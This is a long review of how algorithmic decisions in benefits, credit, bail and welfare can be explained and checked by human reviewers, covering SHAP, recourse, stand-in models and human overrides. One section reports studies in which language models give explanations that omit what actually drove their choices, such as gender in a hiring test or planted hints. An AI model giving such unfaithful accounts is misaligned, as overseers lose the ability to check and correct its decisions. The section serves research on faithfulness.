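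The hospital would find this out if it thought to count those 200 patients separately. According to Buijsman, the philosopher Maya Krishnan holds that such checks can reveal discrimination without any explanation of the model. They work for large groups that somebody has thought of. But ten yes-or-no facts about a person make 1,024 possible combinations, so the benefits office would have about ten claims for each. Even if the model were right about 18 of 20 similar people, its true success rate for that group could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 99%. Rare disasters are just as hard to rule out, because dose-AI could get 300 doses in a row right and still have an error rate of one in a hundred.

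Sometimes the outcome that would test a prediction never appears. Durán and Jongsma discuss an algorithm that predicts whether a premature baby will develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Suppose it warns about 100 babies, doctors give them all antibiotics, and none falls ill. The record would look the same whether the warnings were right and the drugs worked or none of the babies was going to get sepsis. Lenders have a similar problem with the applicants they refuse, and could solve it by lending to some of them at random and accepting some defaults. A hospital would find it much harder to leave randomly chosen babies untreated once its doctors believed the warnings.

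Véliz and colleagues combine this difficulty with a change in the population. They imagine an algorithm that rates how serious a patient's cancer is, while a toxic factory is causing severe cancers in one postcode. When a scan from that area is unclear, the algorithm rightly rates the cancer as severe. Five years later the factory closes and the extra risk disappears, but the algorithm still rates unclear scans from the area the same way. Surgeons remove tumours that would never have done any harm, and because the patients recover, nobody notices the mistake. Véliz and colleagues argue that only randomised trials could reveal it, not the evidence Durán and Jongsma ask for.

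This also weakens the comparison with aspirin, which works the same way from year to year, while many algorithms change as they receive new data. An algorithm that is reliable in one place may also be less reliable in another. Durán and Jongsma accept that Watson for Oncology, a system that recommends cancer treatments, differed in reliability between a New York cancer centre and a hospital in Copenhagen.

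Finally, a system may accurately predict an outcome that matters less to the patient than another. If it recommends the chemotherapy that will prolong life the most, a patient who would rather avoid pain may never learn that it put survival first. Durán and Jongsma reply that the fault is in offering a single option, and that a system could list several treatments while doctors explain the risks. That would help as long as the list included the less painful treatments.

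### What is left for the reviewer

Durán and Jongsma hold that an algorithm's reliability can justify believing its result but not acting on it, so they don't want doctors to simply obey it. Two doctors may both put safety first and accept the same estimate of a baby's risk of sepsis, but one may give antibiotics at once while the other waits for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. The estimate can't determine which of them is right. The doctors have to be able to explain the treatment to the family, though not the algorithm.

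A caseworker can divide the courier's case in the same way. The model's record may justify believing that the claim is 80% likely to contain an error, but the caseworker still has to decide whether that is enough for a phone call, a delay or a refusal. The caseworker also has reason to ask whether the record applies to this claim, since the data may contain a typing error, the office may have changed its form since the last test, or the courier may have a kind of contract that rarely appears in the old claims.

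The caseworker has much less scope to dispute the 80% itself. New evidence such as a payslip is a good reason to revise it, but if the model's record is better than the caseworker's, revising it because it feels too high would probably produce more mistakes. Only the people who tested the model can justify the number, so the caseworker can do no more than pass on their assurance. A courier who asks what is wrong with the claim will learn little from hearing that the model is usually right.

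It therefore matters which decisions rest on the record alone. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the medical debate, finds a compelling case against black boxes that act on their own, but not against every system that lacks an explanation. Buijsman describes a health insurer whose system automatically pays claims that score highly enough. The company checks a selection of these payments to make sure the system is still accurate. Employees examine all the other claims without any advice from the system and end up paying many of them.

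Customers don't need reasons for being paid, and an employee who refuses a claim can give reasons that don't mention the system. If the benefits office worked this way, the model's record would have to justify only examining the courier's claim. The courier would still have to wait while a neighbour with regular hours was paid at once.

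## What explanation tools tell the reviewer

If the caseworker has to examine the courier's claim anyway, the office could show the caseworker more than a score. It could use a model simple enough to read, or keep a complex model and add a post hoc explanation, an account of the model's output that a separate method produces afterwards. Some of these methods divide the score among the facts behind it. Others work out what would have changed the score, imitate the model with a simpler one, or give reasons in ordinary language.

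### Models built to be readable

Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, imagine a law school that admits students by formula. It uses only their college grade average, which goes up to 4.0, and their score on the law school admission test (LSAT), which goes up to 180. The rule is its own explanation:

> Admit the applicant if LSAT ÷ 100 + grade average ÷ 2 is more than 3.5.

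An applicant with 160 and 3.6 gets 1.6 + 1.8 = 3.4 and can see that 171 on the test would have been enough. A reviewer can also see what the rule leaves out, such as the applicant's illness on the day of the test.

Babic and Cohen used made-up data on 150 students to compare a simple weighted sum of this kind with a small neural network. The sum misclassified nine students and the network six, but nobody could easily say how much the test affected the network's results.

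The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks that organisations seldom have to accept such a loss of accuracy. Babic and Cohen report her argument that simple models often do about as well as complex ones when the data consist of meaningful facts, such as a person's age. On records from Broward County, Florida, a model with three rules matched the accuracy of COMPAS, the rearrest tool that ProPublica examined. Rudin also argues that if many different models predict about equally well, at least one is probably readable. And she thinks a post hoc explanation can never be completely faithful, because if it matched the complex model everywhere, people could use the explanation instead.

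Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and colleagues reply that readable models are only some of all possible models, so the best of them may be less accurate than the best overall. This is true, but it doesn't show how large the difference is. The difference is more likely to matter for scans or genetic data, which have millions of inputs that mean nothing individually. Someone also has to find a readable model before it can be used. Babic and Cohen therefore oppose a general ban on opaque models. They would make readable models the default, and might insist on them in criminal justice or organ allocation even if they were somewhat less accurate.

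Rudin's case is strong for the benefits office, whose records contain facts like age and household. The office should at least try a readable model and count the extra mistakes. But the melon rule is readable too, and so was the pneumonia model that counted asthma as a good sign. Rudin's argument also implies that if many models are equally accurate, the office could have chosen one that relied on different facts. A readable rule shows the courier how the office calculated the score, but not why it used this rule instead of another.

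### Sharing out the credit

Feature attribution assigns each input a positive or negative contribution to a score. It needs the model, the facts about one person and some data for comparison. The result is a list of numbers, which might include 12 points added to the courier's risk score for irregular hours and three subtracted for a long tenancy.

The most widely used method is SHAP, short for Shapley additive explanations. It borrows a formula from game theory for dividing a team's earnings among its members:

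φᵢ = Σ [g(T ∪ {i}) − g(T)] ÷ [n × C(n − 1, |T|)]

Here φᵢ is the credit for input i, and n is the number of inputs. The sum runs over every set T of inputs other than i, including the empty set. g(T) is how far the expected output moves from its average once the inputs in T are known, and C(n − 1, |T|) is the number of such sets that are the same size as T. Each input's credit is how much revealing it changes the expected output, averaged over every order in which the inputs could be revealed one at a time. The credits add up to the difference between this person's score and the average score.

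To calculate an expected output, though, the method has to substitute values for the inputs that are still hidden. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) show in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* how much depends on this choice. Their model takes two inputs, x₁ and x₂, but simply outputs x₁. In the data, x₂ always equals x₁, and both are 0 or 1 with a mean of 0.5. In the case to be explained, both are 1, so the output is 1. That is 0.5 above the average output, and the method has to divide this difference between the two inputs.

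| Order of revealing | Hidden input filled in independently | Hidden input filled in from the correlation |
|---|---|---|
| x₁, then x₂ | x₁ gets 0.5, x₂ gets 0 | x₁ gets 0.5, x₂ gets 0 |
| x₂, then x₁ | x₁ gets 0.5, x₂ gets 0 | x₁ gets 0, x₂ gets 0.5 |
| Average credit | x₁ gets 0.5, x₂ gets 0 | x₁ gets 0.25, x₂ gets 0.25 |

The two versions differ only when x₂ comes first. If the method fills in x₁ independently, x₁ is still as likely to be 0 as 1, so the expected output stays at 0.5. If the method uses the correlation, x₂ = 1 means x₁ must be 1 too, so the expected output rises to 1 before x₁ is revealed.

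Suppose x₁ means living in a certain postcode and x₂ means belonging to a certain ethnic group. A reviewer may conclude that the model is harmless if the credit for ethnicity is 0, although the model gives everyone in the group the higher score, or that it uses ethnicity as an input if the credit is 0.25, which it doesn't.

Janzing and colleagues prefer the independent version because they want to know what the program responds to. They stress that the inputs cause the program's output, whatever causes what outside the computer. Neither result shows whether living in that postcode makes anyone default on a loan. The predicted outcome may even cause the input, as when a model predicts a disease from its symptoms.

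*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) fills in the hidden inputs a third way, by working out what would happen if someone actively set the others. If belonging to the group determines where people live, ethnicity gets 0.25. If some third factor explains the match between group and location, ethnicity gets 0. Someone has to know which is true from a source other than the model.

The credits are also easy to misread as advice. For example, on the old credit scorecard that Selbst and Barocas quote, someone who moved in five months ago could get a positive credit for time at their address, even though staying another two months would lower their score by nine points.

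Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a general result of this kind for flexible models such as neural networks. It covers SHAP and a similar method called Integrated Gradients. Suppose a reviewer uses the credits to judge whether raising an input would raise or lower the score. Sensitivity is the guaranteed chance of recognising one kind of effect, and specificity is the guaranteed chance of recognising the other. The theorem is

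specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Someone who ignored the credits and guessed "raise" 80% of the time would correctly identify 80% of the rises and 20% of the falls. Using the credits cannot guarantee a better result.

A guarantee concerns the worst case, and attribution methods might do better on real models. So Bilodeau and colleagues also trained neural networks on standard data sets and tested five methods on them. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing. The other three, which look only at small changes around the case, could do better on simple tables of data. None of the five did much better than guessing on images. The reviewer's answer may therefore depend on which tool the office bought. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model many times with altered inputs, much as Felten suggested.

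Explanations can also change when a model is retrained. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) discusses a credit model that uses both income and debt-to-income ratio, which are strongly correlated. If the lender retrains it 20 times on the same data, changing only the random starting point, SHAP may rank income first about half the time and the debt ratio first the rest. The paper reports unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public data sets.

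They also proved, with a computer checking the proof, that no ranking of correlated inputs can reflect the model faithfully, stay the same after retraining, and put every input above or below every other. If two equally good models rely on the inputs in opposite orders, a faithful ranking has to change with the model. Averaging over at least 25 models makes the ranking stable, but equally useful inputs are then tied.

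This matters less for the courier, whose score came from one particular model that a ranking can truly describe, than it would if the office concluded that the top-ranked fact causes people to file faulty claims.

### What would have changed the score

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the facts that would have led to a different decision, such as "had your income been higher, you would have got the loan". A program searches for the smallest such change. The explanation doesn't need to reveal the rest of the model, and most people can understand it.

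Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, imagine a lender that adds an applicant's salary to five times their bank balance and requires a total of $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000 reaches only $200,000, but would have succeeded with a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000. Both statements are true, and the lender can choose which one to mention.

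But neither is a good plan. If people in this position save 30% of their salary, a $10,000 raise also adds $3,000 to the balance. The balance counts five times, so the total rises by $25,000, and the applicant needs a salary of only $85,000. Knock-on effects can also make advice useless. For example, rice farmers might follow a counterfactual and move to higher ground, but the temperature falls by about one degree every 100 metres, which could cancel the benefit.

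Recourse is a way for a person to get an unfavourable decision reversed. Karimi and colleagues propose causal recourse, which searches for the action that would achieve this with the least effort, taking into account how changing one input affects the others. A lender, for example, would have to know how salary affects savings, and likewise for every other input. Such a complete causal model is often unavailable, according to *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which reports a proof that recourse cannot be guaranteed without one.

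Even perfect causal recourse of this kind addresses only the score, not repayment. The applicant could borrow $5,000 from a cousin, reach a balance of $30,000 and get the loan, while being less able to repay it than before. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, call getting the favorable decision acceptance and distinguish it from improvement, which is a change in the real outcome. Their example is a hospital that uses symptoms to predict which visitors have Covid. A visitor who takes cough drops may be let in but is just as infectious. They would recommend only actions that affect the real outcome, such as vaccination.

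This is in the lender's interest too. A lender that promises loans to everyone who follows bad advice has committed itself to making bad loans, but advice without a promise is less useful. In *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026) explain that if people open dummy credit card accounts to raise their scores, the scores become less accurate, the lender retrains the model, and the advice stops working. Their remedy considers how each action affects both repayment and the score, so the lender needs even more causal knowledge than Karimi and colleagues asked for.

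A reviewer may need a different explanation from the one that helps an applicant. König and colleagues distinguish recourse, meaning what a person can do to get a better decision, from contesting a decision, which requires knowing the model's actual grounds. Good advice on recourse leaves out whatever the person can't change. A tool that told April to get another year's experience wouldn't help Herbert if her college and postcode had also lowered her rank, because he has to look into those two factors.

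### A simpler model standing in for the real one

Another approach is to imitate the complex model with a simple one. The best-known method is LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. To explain the courier's score, it would make many altered copies of the claim, get the model's score for each, and fit a simple weighted sum to the results, with the copies most like the original counting most. It chooses the stand-in model g that minimises

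Σ π(z) [f(z) − g(z)]² + Ω(g)

where z is an altered copy, f is the real model, π(z) is how close the copy is to the original, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. The weights in g are the explanation. Somebody has to decide how to measure closeness and complexity, and Babic and Cohen point out that mathematics can't settle either.

Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, compare such stand-ins to Newton's physics, which works well for everyday engineering but fails at very large or very small scales. Engineers know these limits, but someone given a stand-in model usually doesn't know where it fails. The paper also shows that a single weight can mislead, because it can't express the different ways a feature such as the number of wings affects a classification. Someone who has identified a bee by its six legs and four wings won't change their mind if told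 it has three wings, since it probably lost one. If it has two, it may be a fly. To believe it is a spider, they would want to hear that it has eight legs and no wings.

In the imaginary law school, a stand-in for the neural network works well for applicants with LSAT scores around 165. At 175, the stand-in's minimum grade average is about 3.0, but the network's is about 3.4. An applicant who relied on the stand-in would reapply and be rejected again. The school could fit a second stand-in for applicants like this one, but the two would give different results for other applicants.

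Babic and Cohen call these explanations insincere by design. They compare them to the answer a clerk gives when a prisoner asks why the judge refused parole. The clerk looks through that morning's decisions, notices that everyone who got parole had earned a high school diploma in prison, and gives that as the reason. If those prisoners had all worn blue T-shirts, that would have fitted the decisions equally well.

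The comparison is a little unfair to LIME. The clerk can only look back at one morning's decisions, but a program can resubmit the same prisoner to the model with a different T-shirt and check whether the result changes. Giving two applicants different explanations isn't always insincere either, because a complex model may treat the same fact differently in their cases. The criticism is fair when an organisation presents the stand-in as its actual rule or doesn't tell people where the stand-in stops working.

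Babic and Cohen discuss a more basic objection from the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield. She thinks a bank that refuses a loan should be able to give a legitimate reason, such as a low credit score, but that this need not be the reason that produced the decision. Babic and Cohen reply with the example of two pilots flying one behind the other. The pilot behind has to know why the one in front actually slowed down, because a legitimate reason that wasn't the real one could cause a crash next time. They also imagine a judge who justifies harsh sentences by the defendant's lack of remorse, which looks acceptable in each case on its own, but who does so only when the defendant is Black.

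They accept that courts can't always demand people's real motives, which people may not know themselves. But a readable model's actual grounds are available, so they think it reasonable to insist on them. In their later paper with Savulescu, they come closer to Hadfield's view and ask organisations for good reasons instead of the model's actual grounds. A good reason may be enough to justify rejecting April, but Herbert needs the actual one to find out whether the system made a mistake.

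### Reasons written by a language model

Few caseworkers want to read a list of Shapley values, so organisations increasingly use language models to turn them into prose. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) tested this on unfavourable decisions about credit, promotion and education. They gave five language models each person's details and the three inputs with the largest SHAP values. According to one of the resulting letters, an applicant's 48-month loan counted against them because approved applicants asked for about 18 months on average.

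The letters contained plausible but false statements, which were more common for some social groups because the facts that triggered them were more common in those groups. When the language models had access to a person's sex, age or race, the letters also gave some groups less explanation or described them more negatively, especially groups that have historically faced discrimination. Using a more faithful language model removed the first problem, and withholding those details removed most of the second.

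A true explanation can also be unhelpful. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) describes a family that applies for American public housing. The family has assets above the $100,000 limit and owns a suitable home, and either fact rules it out. A language model correctly explained that the assets were too high. If the family reduces them and reapplies, it will be refused again because of the home.

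Arunkumar V tested 20 language models on seven sets of rules, including rules for food assistance and student aid. Among explanations that gave at least one true reason in full, 37% would have left the person refused even after fixing everything mentioned. The strongest models named enough reasons to reverse the decision in 92% to 99% of refusals with several reasons. Checking whether the stated reasons were correct barely helped to find the explanations that left out too much. A caseworker who signs a refusal letter should therefore also check whether fixing the stated problems would change the decision. The tests used written rules with exact answers, so scores learned from data are likely to be harder to explain.

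In other cases the language model makes the decision itself, for example by screening job applications, and a person supervises it by reading its reasoning. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) distinguishes two ways such reasoning can misrepresent the decision. The reasoning is incomplete if it omits something that influenced the decision, and unsound if it includes something that didn't.

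*Walk the Talk?* (2025) gives an example of a serious omission. The researchers asked GPT-3.5, an early chatbot model, to choose between a man and a woman for a nursing job. It usually chose the woman, and its explanations cited age, character and skills. When the researchers swapped the candidates' genders, those reasons should have favoured the same candidate, now a man, but the model still chose the woman 70% of the time. Its explanations never mentioned gender.

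Newer models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and a reviewer might take such a chain as the missing explanation. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) sets three conditions for relying on one. The chain must determine the answer, it must include everything in the request that affected the answer, and the model must use it, so that changing the chain would change the answer. A model can fail the last condition by getting its answer directly from the request and writing a plausible argument that it doesn't use.

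*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews evidence on whether a model's stated reasoning reflects how it reached its answer. In experiments by Chen and colleagues in 2025, models frequently followed a hint in the question without mentioning it in their reasoning. Emmons and colleagues found that year that the reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the answer. In 2026, Boppana and colleagues reported that models often keep "reasoning" long after they have settled on an answer. If so, the reasoning may be least reliable in easy cases, which a reviewer is also least likely to question. Planted hints are artificial, but *Lie to Me* (2026) cites work that also found frequent unfaithfulness in ordinary use.

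*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), by contrast, finds that models' explanations of themselves do help people predict what the models will do. In its tests on income data, seriously misleading explanations were about 1.6 times as common as usual for education level, but no more common than usual for race, sex or age. This suggests that the explanations didn't specifically hide discrimination. They may not always have disclosed it, though, since they were still seriously misleading at the usual rate.

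A reviewer can test whether a stated reason affected the decision. *Position* (2026) describes a method of changing the factor cited as decisive and checking whether the answer changes accordingly. If a language model's stated reason for ranking April low was her lack of experience, Herbert could add two years to her CV and run the model again. He could also change only her name and college. He would have to repeat each test several times, because language models can give different answers to the same question.

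### Which of the four questions each tool answers

| Tool | How did the model reach this score? | Why does the pattern hold in the world? | Does the pattern fit this person? | Is it a permissible ground? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readable model | Yes, if it is small enough to follow | No | No, but it shows which facts the model ignored | No, but it shows which facts need defending |
| Feature attribution | Partly, depending on how it fills in hidden inputs | No | No | No, and it can mislead about proxies |
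| Counterfactual statement | Partly, by giving one change that would have mattered | No; causal recourse needs this answer from elsewhere | No | No, but changing a protected characteristic can reveal direct use of it |
| Stand-in model | Roughly, for cases close to this one | No | No | No, but it may point to a suspicious fact |
| Written rationale | Only as far as tests show it to be faithful | It may suggest a cause, which someone has to check | It may point to facts in the file, which the reviewer can check | It may offer an argument, which the reviewer has to judge |

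The written rationale seems to do best because it can address every question in fluent sentences, but this is also its main danger. A caseworker who sees "irregular hours: +12" can tell that nobody has explained why irregular hours matter. If a language model adds that people with irregular hours often lose track of their income, the caseworker may stop wondering, even though the office still doesn't know whether its own form is causing the errors.

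## What a reviewer can add to a score

A caseworker who doesn't know why the model flagged the courier can still check the courier's payslips. Whether such checks improve the office's decisions depends on how well the caseworker can tell correct flags from mistaken ones.

The model flags 1,000 claims, of which 300 are faulty and 700 are sound. One caseworker checks the documents behind every flag and clears 560 of the sound claims, but also clears 30 faulty ones by mistake. Of the 410 flags that remain, 270 are correct. A second caseworker clears 5% of the original 1,000 flags at random, and a third randomly clears 59% of them.

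| Caseworker | Wrong flags cleared | Right flags cleared | Flags left | Share of these that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks documents | 560 of 700 | 30 of 300 | 410 | 66% |
| Clears 5% at random | 35 of 700 | 15 of 300 | 950 | 30% |
| Clears 59% at random | 413 of 700 | 177 of 300 | 410 | 30% |

If a reviewer clears a share w of the wrong flags and a share r of the right ones, then

odds that a remaining flag is right = odds before review × (1 − r) ÷ (1 − w)

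For the caseworker who checks documents, the last part is 0.9 ÷ 0.2 = 4.5, which raises the odds from 3:7 to 13.5:7. For a reviewer who clears both kinds of flag at the same rate, it is 1, so the odds don't change.

The first and third caseworkers both override 59% of flags, so an override rate alone doesn't show how well someone reviews. Even a low rate doesn't prove that the review is poor, because a good reviewer would seldom need to override an excellent model.

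Clearing flags at random reduces the number of mistakes in this office. If every remaining flag leads to a refusal, the third caseworker leaves 664 wrong decisions, compared with 900 if nobody clears any flags. The caseworker who checks documents leaves 370. Random clearing helps only because most of the flags were wrong. The office could do as well without a reviewer by raising the cut-off, and probably better, because that would drop the lowest-scoring claims first. A fair test of reviewers therefore compares them with the model at the same number of flags.

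### What the reviewer knows and the model doesn't

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI and judges, describe the two kinds of prediction like this:

model's prediction = f(X)
judge's prediction = g(X, U, ε)

X stands for the recorded facts, such as age and criminal history. U stands for facts about the case that the model never receives, such as an expression of remorse or a gang tattoo. The last term, ε, is noise, such as the judge's tiredness or a defendant's manner, which can affect the judge's prediction but reveals little about the risk. The functions f and g describe how the model and the judge turn information into a prediction. A judge who looks beyond the record may use U to predict better than the model, but is also exposed to ε.

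In the courier's case, U could include the fuel receipts, which the model never received. It could also include knowledge of how errors get into the data. A caseworker who has watched people struggle with the single box for weekly pay knows that a strange figure in it may be an honest attempt to describe an irregular month. Talking to the courier can also reveal something nobody would have thought to look for, such as that the employer refunds fuel through the payroll.

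Finally, a caseworker may notice that a claim is unlike the ones the model was trained on, for example because the courier spends two months of every year working on a fishing boat.

None of this requires an explanation of the score, though it helps to know which facts went into it. A caseworker who doesn't know that the model has already counted irregular hours may count them again as a reason for suspicion.

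### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

A computer fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, let researchers study whether reviewers can spot a bad score. Workers at the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016, the county began showing them a score from 1 to 20, based on records about the family. Some scores were wrong, often because a database query had returned zero when it shouldn't have. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) worked out the correct scores and compared them with the workers' decisions on 11,802 reports.

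Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low and about 30% of the others. They were less successful with scores that were too high. The riskiest reports carried a flag that required an investigation unless a supervisor agreed to skip it. Workers investigated 66% of all flagged reports and 57% of those flagged by mistake.

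The workers had listened to the call and could open the county's records, which were correct even when the tool had misread them. They had also learned to do the job before the tool existed. They saw no explanation of the score. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that a list of the tool's inputs might have exposed the fault, but might also have persuaded workers that they didn't need to check the records.

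The main standard for judging the workers' choices is the corrected score, which is only another prediction. Some independent evidence also supports their choices. Among investigated families with a displayed score between 11 and 15, social workers opened a case for more than half of those whose score had been too low and for 15% of the rest, though these decisions were also judgments. A larger limitation is that the fault produced the sort of mistake that anyone with the right records could find. The study gives much less reason to think that the workers could improve on a score calculated from correct data.

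### Judges who overrule a bail algorithm

Bail judges face that harder task. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large city on the American east coast. An algorithm recommended releasing or detaining each defendant before trial, based on the risk of a new arrest or a missed court date. The judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain, or 18% overall.

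The researchers could not observe what detained defendants would have done if released. But cases reached the judges more or less at random, and some judges released nearly everyone below a given risk score. By extrapolating from the differences between judges, the researchers estimated how many of the defendants below each score would have got into trouble if all of them had been free. They could then calculate, for each judge,

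ΔM = M(judge) − M(algorithm at the judge's own release rate)

where M is the share of released defendants who are arrested again or miss a court date. If ΔM is above zero, the judge's overrides have made the decisions less accurate. Using the same release rate on both sides matters because a judge who simply detains more people would otherwise look like a better predictor.

On average, the judges' overrides of the algorithm raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Nearly 70% of the judges did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random. Ninety per cent did worse than the algorithm, and the remaining 10% did better.

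The good judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, at similar scores and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. The researchers trained a second algorithm to imitate the judges' decisions from the recorded facts alone. The other judges did worse than their imitations, but the good judges did better, so whatever else they were considering must have helped.

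A survey suggested that the extra information concerned mental health, drug use and money, which the more accurate judges cared more about. The less accurate judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. They also overreacted to bad news or, in Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's terms, responded to ε. After a case in which another defendant had been arrested for serious violence while on release, they became much more likely to detain low-risk people, with no detectable gain in accuracy.

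These judges had little chance to learn anything from the defendants. They generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which took place by video link, usually lasted less than five minutes and seldom included a question from the judge. A caseworker who telephones the courier could reasonably hope to do better. Giving discretion only to the best judges would also be hard, because most estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to show who the best ones are.

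*Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), by Angelova and colleagues, is a follow-up study of judges facing a contested election. Shortly before the vote, the judges became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, and soon afterwards they returned to their earlier behavior. Misconduct rates hardly changed, so public scrutiny had reduced overrides without making the decisions noticeably more accurate.

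### Birds and hotel reviews

Laboratory experiments show a similar divide. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023 that had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combinations outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g), but fell 0.23 short of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

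The average hides two opposite results. Where people were better than the AI, adding the AI improved on the people by 0.46. Where the AI was better, adding people made the results worse than the AI's own by 0.54. One of the experiments in the collection shows both. It used the same screen layout and an AI that was right 73% of the time on each task:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
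| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust their own opinion. The people who judged hotel reviews did barely better than chance, so they had little basis for deciding when the AI was wrong. This hypothesis also fits the bail judges. Explaining the AI's answer to people, or showing them how confident the AI was, made no significant difference on average.

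The experiments predate today's much stronger models, which presumably beat unaided people at more of these tasks. But the analysis covers only tasks that people and AI could each do alone. Someone identifying a bird looks at the same picture as the AI, but a caseworker can obtain documents the model has never had, and so may be in the position of the birdwatchers. With only the claim form and the score, the caseworker would be closer to the people guessing about hotels.

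### Reasons to depart from an accurate score

Accuracy is a fair test for bail judges because the law in that city lets them consider only the risk of misconduct. Other reviewers do more than predict, so their overrides are harder to evaluate.

Assamidanov and Powell (2023), in *Striking a Balance*, studied parole in Georgia, where a score from 1 to 10 determines how closely officers should supervise someone. They compared people whose scores were next to a boundary between two supervision levels, and made use of the random assignment of parolees to officers. When officers chose stricter supervision than the score called for, fewer of the parolees were arrested again within three years. When officers chose lighter supervision, there was no significant difference in rearrests. The officers may have recognised people who were riskier than their scores suggested. But an override also changes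 the supervision a person receives, and closer supervision may have prevented crimes whoever received it. If so, officers with no special insight could have produced the same result.

Some reviewers may accept a prediction but still decide against it. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) summarises a study by Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac of sentencing in Virginia, where judges were given risk scores. The scores affected sentences, but judges remained lenient towards young defendants with high scores, and the gains in public safety that the tool's designers expected did not appear. A judge may believe that young people are more likely to reoffend and still think they deserve another chance. This leniency would be a mistake if the only purpose of sentencing were to prevent reoffending, but sentencing has other purposes too.

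Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that algorithms have so far had modest effects at most in bail and sentencing. Judges often override them, and there is little evidence about when doing so helps.

Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, gives a reason for human review that does not depend on better predictions. The reason is individual justice, the idea that each case should be decided on its own merits, without comparing it to earlier cases or generalising from them. He argues that only human judgment can meaningfully provide this. For example, a model gives two couriers with the same recorded facts the same score even if their circumstances differ, but a caseworker can make an exception for one of them because of something that was not recorded.

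Schauer would object that the caseworker is generalising too, but a looser version of Binns's distinction is still useful. A reviewer can consider facts and arguments that nobody listed in advance, which an algorithm with fixed inputs can't do.

Binns recognises that this openness conflicts with treating people consistently. If one caseworker accepts the courier's story about fuel and another rejects the same story from a neighbour, the neighbour has a legitimate complaint, even if both caseworkers considered the cases carefully. Binns also warns that some people may get more human judgment than others. A claimant who can explain a payslip fluently by phone will probably benefit more from a sympathetic hearing than one who can't.

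Exceptions can be uneven even when every caseworker is fair. In *Budgeting Discretion*, Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026) model a caseworker who can make only a limited number of exceptions, because places in better housing are scarce or managers will object. With one exception left and two decisions to make, the caseworker should use it on the first household only if the benefit is at least as large as the expected benefit of saving it for the second. Suppose the second household is equally likely to gain ten months in stable housing or none. Its expected gain is five months, so a first household that would gain four months is turned down. The same household would get the exception if its case were the last decision of the year.

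Pokharel and colleagues used past decisions to reconstruct the rule that caseworkers normally followed, then compared the model with records from homelessness services in St. Louis. Caseworkers made more exceptions to place households in a type of housing when places in it had recently become available. Exceptions were also most common on Mondays and early in the financial year. Staffing and the timing of applications could explain the calendar pattern, but a household's chance of an exception seems to have depended partly on when it arrived. The override rate is therefore not a reliable measure of the algorithm's mistakes.

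### How much a yes or no can change

A reviewer with good information also needs a way to affect the decision. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* classifies arrangements by how the reviewer's answers can affect the result. It treats the reviewer as an "oracle", a term from the theory of computation for a source that a program can stop and consult. A question to the reviewer counts as real only if different answers can lead to different results.

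The paper illustrates three arrangements with a route planner:

- In trivial monitoring, the program proposes one route and the driver accepts or rejects it. The driver can prevent a bad result but cannot produce another.
- In an endpoint action, the program offers several routes and the driver picks one. There is one real question, at the end.
- In an involved interaction, the driver helps from the start, by deciding when to leave, how many stops to make and what matters most, and the program recalculates after each answer.

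Suppose the benefits system proposes adding £400 to the courier's declared income, and the caseworker can only approve or stop the change. The caseworker finds that £250 was a fuel refund and £150 was undeclared pay. Approving the change would overstate the courier's income by £250, but stopping it would leave out the £150. In an involved interaction, the caseworker could correct this by entering the refund and having the system recalculate the payment.

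The conversation saves the office from having to choose from a list of every possible result at the end. Twenty yes-or-no questions have 1,048,576 possible sets of answers, too many for anyone to choose from sensibly. The questions also show some of what the program is doing at each stage, which a single final result does not.

According to the paper, involved interaction is therefore preferable, but it has two drawbacks. After a long exchange, it is hard to tell whether a mistake came from one of the caseworker's answers or one of the program's calculations, and so to decide who is responsible. And even if the caseworker answers many questions, the answers may change the result very little.

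More power does not make a reviewer more accurate. The bail judges could release or detain anyone they liked, and most of them made the decisions worse when they used this freedom. Even trivial monitoring can be valuable if the reviewer is good at recognising when to stop, because seeing that a decision is wrong is often easier than making a better one. A driver, for example, can often see that a route leads into a lake more easily than they can plan another.
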